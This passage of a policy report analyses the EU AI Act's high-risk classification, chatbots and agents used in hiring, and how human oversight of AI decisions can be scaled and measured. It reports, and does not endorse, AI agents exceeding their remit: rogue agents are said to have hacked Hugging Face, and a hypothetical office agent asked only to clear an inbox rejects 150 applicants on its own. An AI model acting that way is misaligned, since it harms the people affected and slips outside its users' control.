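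Providers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one program extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results. The Commission would treat the three programs as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

The provider judges for itself whether an exception applies. It must record its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database, where employers can look it up. An authority can fine the provider if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions may be narrower than many providers expect.

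The exemptions may be too wide in one respect. The Commission exempts the CV database because it considers that organising CVs has no material impact on who gets the job. But suppose the software fails to recognise the accountant's foreign diploma and leaves her qualifications field blank. A recruiter who searches for people with an accounting qualification will not find her. The result is much the same as if the ranking tool had put her 1,400th, yet nobody has to design the database so that a recruiter can notice the error.

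### Systems that can do almost anything

A chatbot can draft letters, explain tax forms and compare CVs, and its provider has probably not listed every use. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, if a provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

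A disclaimer alone does not keep a system out of the high-risk category. If a provider's terms of service prohibit using the system for hiring but its advertising shows a recruiter comparing CVs with it, the system is still high-risk. The limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

This interpretation brings capability into a test that is supposed to be about purpose. Normally, a capability does not make a system high-risk. For example, the Commission says that software for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person who submits one. The tender software seems to differ because it has a definite purpose, whereas the general chatbot's provider has left the purpose open. A provider could object that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and that a provider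 who says nothing about hiring has not specified it. The Commission could answer that "for any task" is a specification, and that it includes hiring. The CJEU may eventually have to decide.

If the Commission's view holds, the provider of a chatbot that excludes no uses will have to make it possible to oversee the chatbot's use in hiring, lending and asylum decisions, among others. One general screen could hardly support oversight of all these uses well. Most providers will probably exclude them instead, which is cheaper. Paragraph 12 concerns how providers describe their products and does not require them to block any use. A provider that wanted to enforce an exclusion for hiring could make the chatbot decline to rank people when somebody uploads a batch of CVs, though it would also have to let a jobseeker compare two versions of her own CV.

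### An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot

Suppose the employer with 2,000 applications doesn't buy the ranking tool, and a recruiter instead uploads the applications to a general chatbot in batches, asks it to score each one out of 100, and reads the top 60. Who has the provider's duties then depends on what the chatbot company wrote about its product.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

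| What the chatbot company does | Who has the provider's duties | What the employer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Sells an assistant "for any task" and excludes nothing | The chatbot company | A deployer's duties |
| Prohibits hiring in its terms, but advertises a template for comparing CVs | The chatbot company | A deployer's duties |
| Clearly excludes hiring in all its materials | The employer, because it changed the purpose | A provider's and a deployer's duties |
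| Supplies the AI to a software firm, which sells a hiring tool under its own name | The software firm | A deployer's duties |

A deployer's duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. In the first case, the chatbot company may not accept that its product is high-risk, and its manual may not cover hiring. The employer would then have to work out for itself what its recruiters should look for.

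The third case is the hardest for the employer. It would have to prepare the technical documentation and the monitoring plan, complete the conformity assessment, and ensure that its recruiters can understand and override the scores, all without the information it needs. The original provider must normally help a company that takes over its role, but Article 25 makes an exception if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion therefore moves the duties to the employer and also removes the employer's right to the documents.

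A large bank might manage this by testing the chatbot on old applications. A firm with 30 employees could not realistically do so, and would be better off reading the applications itself or buying a tool designed for hiring. Lawmakers may have wanted this, since the rule gives employers a reason to choose a product whose provider accepts responsibility for it, if they know the rule exists.

If 10,000 employers buy a chatbot whose intended use excludes hiring and 2% of them rank applicants with it anyway, 200 employers become providers, mostly without realising it. An authority would have to find and check 200 companies instead of one. The chatbot company could find them more easily, because it may be able to see how customers use its product, but it has no high-risk duties because it excluded hiring.

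It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. For example, a recruiter may paste three CVs into a chatbot once, without telling anyone and against her employer's instructions. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to address such cases. None of these duties apply to the employer before December 2027, but the GDPR's limits on automated decisions already apply, regardless of the uses described in the chatbot's manual.

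### Human review as a reason for exemption

In all these cases, the classification under the draft guidelines stays the same even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission writes that "human involvement cannot change the purpose and area" in which a provider intends its system to be used. A tool that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk even if recruiters can review, override or add to its recommendations. Requiring a person to take part isn't enough for a provider to escape high-risk status, though human involvement can help to show, for example, that a system's task is merely preparatory.

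The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. If having an overseer were enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, the provider would no longer have to make sure that the overseer could do the job.

American law on medical software gives human review more weight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, but it must not analyse medical images or signals. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

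A program that suggests a blood pressure drug could qualify for the exemption if it shows the doctor the clinical guideline and the patient data behind the suggestion. Software that analyses images is excluded, so a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans could not qualify even if it explained its results well. The FDA has reasoned that software for emergencies also falls outside the exemption, since a doctor with seconds to act has no time to review the basis for a suggestion.

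The FDA became more lenient toward software that recommends a single option when it revised its guidance in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce medical device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add poor alternatives just to qualify. But a doctor who sees one recommendation may be less likely to think of another.

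The American rule also depends on intended use, but it counts the clinician's role as part of that use. This rewards developers for making software that doctors can check. It also keeps the FDA from spending time on programs that do little more than apply a published guideline. Doctors can be trusted with this role more than most overseers because they have years of training, can examine the patient, and are professionally responsible for the treatment.

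The exemption is weak because it depends on whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation, and the developer does not have to show that doctors do. A language model's explanation for recommending a drug may also be convincing without describing how the model reached the recommendation. A doctor who checks the explanation will catch errors in it but may miss a fault it leaves out.

The American approach would work badly in hiring. Suppose the ranking tool displayed "no accounting qualification found" beside the accountant's name, with a link to her CV. The tool might be exempt because a recruiter could review the basis of the score by clicking the link, but with four seconds for each file, she would rarely do so. An exemption for human review makes more sense if the developer has first tested, in realistic conditions, whether people catch the system's errors. Neither the American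 exemption nor the EU's classification rules require such a test.

### Rules based on use and rules based on capability

Lawmakers could also regulate AI according to what it can do, whatever its declared purpose. The EU uses both approaches. According to the European Parliament, the AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A model is the trained core of a product such as a chatbot, and the system is the product a company builds around it.

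The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion fragments would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

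A recruiter who ranked applicants with both models would probably notice little difference. Even a simple formula with ten variables could produce the career-break penalty. This is the best argument for rules based on use. The harm in hiring depends on how many people the employer judges, what it does with the scores and whether applicants can appeal, and measuring the model reveals none of these. Rules based on use also require no overseer for most people, such as somebody who asks a very capable model for a recipe.

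The case for capability-based rules is strongest for harms that fall outside any declared purpose. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks is dangerous even if its provider sells it for writing emails, because criminals will ignore the intended use and the model may cause harm without being asked to. Uuk cites a Financial Times report in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. A list of intended uses could not have covered this incident, because OpenAI did not offer breaking into another company's systems as a use.

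The developer is also the only company that can examine the model thoroughly. It can test for a dangerous capability once, before thousands of customers build products on the model. If the rules depended only on use, each customer would have to test for the same capability with much less access.

Capability-based rules also need human oversight, but it takes place inside the company that develops the model. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission supports, although only harmonised standards would give them a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code has providers assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people responsible must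 have enough staff, money, information and computing power. They might stop the release of a model that can attack power grids, but their job would not lead them to find the misread diplomas.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, a weakness these rules share with the self-assessment of hiring tools. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a provider used. A threshold based on computing power also becomes less reliable as developers learn to train models more efficiently, because a new model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Testing capabilities directly avoids this problem, but a model may have an ability that the test fails to bring out.

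Rules on use and rules on capability are therefore poor substitutes for each other. An employer needs rules on use even if its chatbot runs on a weak model. The public would still need rules on capability if every provider described its product honestly. Intended use seems the better basis for deciding whether applicants need protection, but it does not determine how much oversight they need, because a tool for 20 applications can have the same purpose as a tool for 2,000.

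### The intended purpose of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, often with access to other software. An agent told by an employer to find an accountant might write the advertisement, search a database of CVs, compare the applicants, arrange interviews with some and reject the rest.

Some of these steps would be exempt if separate programs performed them, such as arranging interviews, which is a narrow procedural task. But the European Commission would treat linked actions as a whole if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, so the hiring agent is high-risk. An agent that only arranges interviews and has no part in choosing the applicants would still be exempt. Under paragraph 12, the provider of an agent sold "for any office work" must, as with chatbots, either consistently exclude hiring or accept the duties that come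 with it.

Intended use is difficult to apply to an agent, which partly decides for itself how to carry out a task. Suppose a manager tells a general office agent to clear the personnel department's inbox. The agent finds 200 unanswered applications, compares them with the job description and rejects the weakest 150, so those applicants lose their chance of a job. The provider had excluded hiring as a use, and the manager only wanted a tidy inbox. The Commission's rule on linked actions applies if the actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose, and it is hard to say that anyone intended one here. It is equally doubtful whether the employer changed the agent's purpose under Article 25.

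Long tasks make such surprises more likely, even if the provider has described the intended purpose perfectly. If an agent takes 40 steps and has an independent 1% chance of leaving that purpose at each one, it will do so at least once in about a third of its tasks.

Capability-based rules help with part of this. Before release, a provider can test whether an agent stays within its instructions and whether it works around restrictions. Such tests are useful whatever the agent's purpose. But they might not identify the inbox case as a failure, because the agent did what the manager asked and had permission to send email. To catch it, the test would have to treat rejecting an applicant as a serious decision, which requires knowing how the agent will be used.

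EU bodies have only begun to consider the subject. According to Uuk, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents in November as one of two possible topics for future work.

In the meantime, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions protects the 150 applicants better than the AI Act's classification does, because it applies to decisions that an organisation actually makes. The employer would have to answer for the rejections even though nobody planned them. The employer can also prevent them by limiting the agent's permissions. If the agent cannot open applications, or cannot send a rejection without a recruiter's approval, the employer does not have to predict how the agent will interpret an instruction to clear the inbox.

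## How human intervention can be scaled to risk

The AI Act requires human oversight to be "commensurate" with a system's risks, but sets no scale for this. An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants can vary the oversight in several ways. It can give the review to a recruiter, a specialist in foreign diplomas, or somebody outside the company, and it can let one person decide or involve two. Reviewers can read every application or only the doubtful ones, and spend ten seconds or ten minutes on each. The employer can also authorize them to change one applicant's rank, or to stop the whole tool if they suspect that it treats a group badly.

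Most of these choices use the same limited hours. In 100 hours, recruiters can read 6,000 files for one minute each or 600 files for ten minutes each. If two people must independently spend ten minutes on each file, they can cover only 300. A rule that only demands more human review leaves the employer to decide whether to reduce the number of files read, the time spent on each, or the number of readers per file.

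### Matching the mode of oversight to the risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the mode of human oversight to the level of risk. An organisation first describes how it will use the system and assesses what could go wrong. It then chooses a human on the loop for low risks, a human in the loop for medium and high risks, or a human in command for especially sensitive uses, such as defence.

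One example of a low-risk use is an AI system that processes reports of non-serious harmful events in clinical trials. It handles most reports alone and passes those it cannot interpret, or that may be serious, to a person. The risk is low only as long as the system recognises the serious reports. If it files one as routine, the person overseeing the system has no reason to look at it.

Time also limits this approach. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can delay urgent decisions, for example in emergency medicine. An automatic emergency brake in a car carries a high risk but would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval. For such systems, people have to do most of their oversight earlier, during design and testing. Choosing the mode of oversight therefore requires considering whether a person could act in time, as well as how dangerous the decision is.

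### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government requires its own departments to use a scale of this kind. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by their likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. The table shows some requirements from the April 2023 version.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
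|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical effects** | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | Very high, irreversible, permanent |
| **Human role in decisions** | None required | None required | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | As for Level III |
| **Expert review of the system** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
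| **Staff training** | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and repeated courses, with a check that staff completed them |
| **Approval before use** | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can replace the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may also cover AI agents. If so, an agent at Level III could sort a department's inbox but could not reject anyone by itself.

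Requirements for training, expert review and approval increase in steps, but the human role changes only once, between Levels II and III. Up to Level II, a system can refuse someone without anyone looking at the case, while from Level III a person must decide. The 2023 text does not specify how long that person should take or what they should check, so a recruiter with four seconds for each file could arguably comply.

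The Government of Canada's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have brought the requirements for Levels I and II closer to those for Levels III and IV by changing both. At Levels I and II, people would check the system's quality and could override its decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would have to review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have to record overrides and use them to find faults. According to the government's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments to the directive aimed to increase transparency, strengthen the accountability of senior officials, and improve testing and monitoring.

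A department finds its level by completing a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A risk score of up to 25% of the available points means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it can take 15% off its risk score.

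That deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose a department wants to use the ranking tool to hire accountants, and the tool scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, the tool's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the tool could then reject applicants by itself.

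This is partly reasonable, because one of the precautions is a process for challenging decisions, which makes mistakes easier to reverse. But the department also earns points for protecting privacy, and storing the accountant's data carefully does not help her if the tool misreads her diploma.

Adding up points can also hide a severe risk among mild ones. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total, so a system with the worst possible answers to all of them would still be at Level II if it scored zero on the rest. No real system would do that, but a few very bad answers do not automatically put a system in the top levels. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For questions about risk, a department that has investigated less may therefore end up with less oversight.

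### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

Canada's levels determine when a person must decide, but include little about that person's working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor addressed those conditions in May 2026 in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use the checklist to assess their own arrangements, but it is not a test of legal compliance.

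The EDPS says that overseers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. Those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions should also have compulsory breaks to recover. The EDPS gives no figures, but an employer can work out its own. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application properly and can concentrate for six hours a day, she can review at most 36 applications a day, and an employer that gives her 300 makes it impossible for her to read them all properly.

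For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person review the case independently, with a documented way to break ties. The effect of a second reviewer depends on how disagreements are resolved. Suppose each of two recruiters would correct 70% of the tool's errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct results, and their mistakes are independent. If either can change the result, they correct 91% of the errors but wrongly override about 2% of the correct results. If both must agree, they correct only 49% of the errors but almost never wrongly override a correct result. Under the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification, one checker who doubts a match is enough to stop it, so that rule favours catching false matches.

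Overseers should also have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the entire system, without risking punishment, when they suspect a general fault. A recruiter who finds a third misread diploma in one morning could then halt the rejections while someone investigates.

The remaining measures check the overseers. The organisation periodically has them decide cases without the system, and regularly inserts artificial errors where this will not affect real people or impair the overseers' work. It records how accurately and quickly they respond. It also audits a fixed share of past decisions, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable ones. In hiring, the audit would include some applicants the employer invited and some it rejected.

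If staff almost never override a system, it may be excellent, or they may be trusting it too much, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out. Planted errors help distinguish the two. Suppose recruiters change one ranking in a thousand. If they also find nine of ten planted errors, the tool probably makes few mistakes of that kind. If they find only one of the ten, the low override rate is almost no evidence that the tool is accurate.

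A high override rate is a warning too. Like Green, the EDPS thinks an organisation should fix a system that needs frequent human intervention instead of relying on staff to correct it, but the EDPS does not define "frequent".

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Limiting workloads and adding a second reviewer do not help if the reviewers lack something else they need. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

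An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The means she needs depend on how the system is used. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard the result and report problems to the provider. The overseer lacks causal power if the button does nothing or the organisation ignores her objections by default.

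In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so more or better advisers would not have solved the problem.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. For example, a recruiter can correct the accountant's ranking without understanding the software, as long as she recognises the diploma and knows how to change the result.

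These two conditions can affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw drones with the help of decision support. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. How knowledgeable they felt may differ from what they knew.

Self-control means that the overseer can choose what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion, or a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on, can take this ability away. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. The employer can also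 weaken her intentions by accident. If she has to write a report every time she overrides the tool, she may leave some errors uncorrected.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) show how task design can make oversight harder. They asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review two exercises with 41 answers each, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade too generously. The workshops explored what overseers need, but did not measure whether the preferred approaches caught more errors.

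Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, and leave open how effective it must be for each use. But all four conditions are necessary, so an organisation cannot make up for a missing one by adding more of another. Giving a recruiter ten extra minutes does not help if her manager has forbidden her to change the result. On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible. An overseer who lacked one of those three should therefore not be blamed, or at least not alone.

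### Calculating the errors that remain

These choices affect how many errors remain. Suppose a system makes *E* errors, and the organisation sends a share *c* of them to human reviewers, who correct a share *d* of those they see. The reviewers correct *Ecd* errors, which leaves *E*(1 − *cd*).

Reviewers also make errors of their own. They see *R* outputs that were already correct and wrongly override a share *w* of them, which adds *wR* errors. In total:

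errors left = *E*(1 − *cd*) + *wR*

The selection of cases determines *c* and *R*. The overseers' time, knowledge, power and motivation largely determine *d* and *w*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large employer's tool assesses 10,000 applications and gets 400 wrong. If recruiters spend three minutes on every application, they correct 40% of the errors. If software instead flags 1,500 doubtful applications, which contain 240 of the errors, and recruiters spend ten minutes on each, the extra time lets them correct 70% of the errors they see. In both cases, they wrongly override 1% of the correct results they see.

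| | Review all 10,000 | Review the flagged 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 500 hours | 250 hours |
| Errors that recruiters see | 400 | 240 |
| Errors they correct | 160 | 168 |
| Errors they miss or never see | 240 | 232 |
| Correct results they wrongly override | 96 | About 13 |
| **Errors left** | **336** | **About 245** |

Reviewing only the flagged applications takes half as long as reviewing all 10,000 and leaves about 91 fewer errors. Better corrections account for only eight of these, and the other 83 or so are avoided because recruiters see fewer of the 9,600 correct results and so wrongly change fewer of them.

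For the same reason, a full review can do more harm than good. The recruiters correct 160 errors, so if they wrongly overrode at least 160 (about 1.7%) of the 9,600 correct results, the employer would do no better than with no review. If they reviewed only the flagged applications, they could wrongly override up to about 13% of the correct results among them before this happened.

The advantage of selective review depends on how well the software selects applications. If the employer picked 1,500 at random, they would contain about 60 errors, and roughly 372 errors would remain at the end, more than after the full review. With the other figures unchanged, the two arrangements leave the same number of errors when the flagged applications contain about 28% of the tool's errors, or 111 of the 400. To match the full review, the software therefore has to be nearly twice as good as chance at finding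 errors. Reviewing everything would also leave fewer errors if recruiters corrected more than about 63% of errors in three-minute reviews, a higher rate than the example assumes, though it would still take twice as long.

The employer could spend the 250 hours it saves on reviewing a random sample of the 8,500 unflagged applications. Another 1,500 files would contain about 28 errors. Recruiters would correct 20 of them and wrongly override about 15 correct results, a net gain of five. This gain is very small, but the employer would also learn what sort of error the software fails to flag, and could then change which applications are selected for review.

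### How to choose the cases

The obvious cases for a person to review are those in which the system is least certain. Sterz and colleagues describe a more exact version of this approach, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of possible answers instead of one, and its designers guarantee that the set will contain the right answer with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people and systems have made more accurate decisions when the person's choice was limited to this set.

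The guarantee normally holds on average, not for every kind of case. Suppose it is 95%, and 1% of applicants have a foreign diploma that the tool misreads. The tool could give wrong answers with high confidence for all of them and still meet the guarantee. None of these applicants would then reach a recruiter, even though the selection works well for everyone else.

Breast screening is an example of matching human effort to risk while still having a radiologist read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the images with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk. The software also supported the radiologists as they read. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden.

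The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. With the software, they also did 44.2% less reading, with no significant rise in false alarms. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of the images went to a single radiologist, which explains most of the reduction in reading. If 90% of images need one reading and 10% need two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% less.

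Finding more cancers at screening would be less impressive if doctors also missed more. They can check by counting interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds in women whose last mammogram seemed clear. According to the *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper, interval cancers were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant.

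This is good evidence that an organisation can cut human work where the risk is low without losing accuracy. We cannot tell from it how much of the gain came from how readers were allocated, because the software also helped them to read. It is weaker evidence for a hiring system in which nobody reads most applications, because at least one radiologist saw every mammogram. A missed cancer also becomes apparent eventually, whereas an employer that rejects a good accountant does not discover its mistake, because the accountant works somewhere else.

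### What a count of errors leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight, regardless of its effect on the person concerned. A hiring tool may waste an hour of the employer's time on an interview by ranking a weak applicant too high, or deny a strong applicant the job by ranking her too low. An employer could give the second kind of error ten times the weight, but could not determine by experiment whether ten is the right number. Canada's levels reflect severity more roughly, based on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed.

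Severity also affects how much review is worth doing. If the recruiters in the example spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 applications and still corrected 70% of the errors they saw, they would leave 216 errors instead of 245. This would take 1,667 hours instead of 250, or roughly 50 extra hours for each further error removed. Few employers would spend that much time to improve a shortlist, but a government that decides asylum claims could reasonably think 50 hours justified to avoid sending somebody back to a place where she is in danger.

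The total also doesn't show which applicants the remaining errors affect. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors concern foreign diplomas, and the software flags only ten of these but 230 of the other 300. Recruiters who spend ten minutes on each flagged file correct seven of the ten, so 93 applicants with foreign diplomas still have the wrong result. If the recruiters had spent three minutes on every file, they would have corrected 40 of these errors and left 60. Reading only the flagged files leaves fewer errors overall but is much worse for this group. An employer would notice this only if it calculated the remaining errors for each group separately.

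Selective review also changes the legal position of people whose cases nobody reviews. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines selective human intervention as a remedy for discrimination, points out that data protection law limits how organisations can design it. If the employer rejects any of the 8,500 unflagged applicants on the tool's result alone, those rejections are solely automated decisions, even if recruiters read the other 1,500 files carefully. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows such decisions with safeguards such as a right of appeal. An employer in the EU would have to qualify for an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR or give recruiters enough time to consider the unflagged applications too.

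## Can the people assigned to oversight catch errors?

The last example used an invented figure for the share of errors that recruiters corrected. Researchers have measured the real share in hiring, lending, medicine, courts and software development, and their results vary widely. Overseers can accept bad advice (automation bias) or reject good advice (algorithm aversion). An employer that guards only against automation bias may end up with recruiters who ignore the tool when it is right.

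### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

A large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found more aversion to AI than obedience to it. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train software to predict from a few personal details who would do well. Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two of these people, either as workers for the adding task or as borrowers. The professionals earned more if the people they picked did well.

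About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals followed both systems equally often, but it doesn't give the rate. Even when the system put one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without that figure, a reader could easily conclude that people do whatever an AI system recommends. An earlier summary, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making*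 (2024), was more accurate in stating that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

The people whom hiring professionals chose solved about 60 sums on average, whether or not the professionals had AI advice. The average would have been 65 if the professionals had always followed the generic system's advice, and 61 if they had always followed the fair system's. These figures may overstate the software's advantage, because the researchers trained it on results from the same people it then graded.

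Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, they chose Italians less often, and male participants switched from favouring women to favouring men. With the fair system, male participants no longer favoured women, but German participants still favoured Germans. The overseers let through some of the generic system's bias and added their own bias when using the fair system. Nobody would notice a shift of five percentage points in 12 choices, but over 1,000 choices it would give 50 places to different people.

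Participants also had little insight into their own decisions. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more than the others did. The two groups rated their systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which was which. An employer therefore can't find out by asking its recruiters whether they are overseeing a tool properly.

The task was very different from ordinary recruitment. Participants saw six facts about each person and no CV, and their job was to add up numbers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that 13 participants agreed to be interviewed. They questioned whether software could grade a job interview at all, which may partly explain why so few followed it. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view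 of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

### Participants who copied the bias

*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 American experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, found almost the opposite. Its 528 participants were adults recruited online, most with little or no hiring experience. They had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from another group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI, then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

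Every participant had to pick three applicants, so anyone who avoided the unqualified one had to favour one group. The table gives the estimated share of cases in which participants chose both white applicants and one of the others.

| What the AI recommended | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white applicants | 75% | 70% |
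| Mostly applicants from the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only applicants from the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed severe bias in the AI's recommendations in 85% to 91% of cases. They matched moderate bias almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the moderately biased AI recommended white applicants about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices under some of the biased conditions.

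Because the four CVs were about equally good, these figures don't show that people would follow a tool that passed over an obviously better applicant. Participants needed some way to choose, and the AI provided one. Each choice was defensible on its own, and the discrimination is visible only when the choices are looked at together. The same is true of the career-break penalty in the ranking tool.

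Some participants may also have been paying little attention. In 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), they picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers left these rounds out of the analysis.

The difference between 55% and 90% probably comes more from the tasks than from the people. The European professionals had just stated their preferences on age, income and education, and the applicants they were choosing between differed in these respects. They also knew whether their system could lead them to discriminate. The Americans had fewer reasons of their own to prefer any applicant. This suggests that people follow a tool most closely when they have no other basis for choosing, which may be most of the time when they review 2,000 similar applications.

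### Doctors and judges

Wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system can mislead even experienced radiologists, although experience helps a good deal. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of images when the suggestion was right, but for only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

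In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. This group scored about 73% for its diagnoses, against 85% for the doctors with error-free advice. The trial was small, and AI models have improved greatly since. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder for a doctor to spot.

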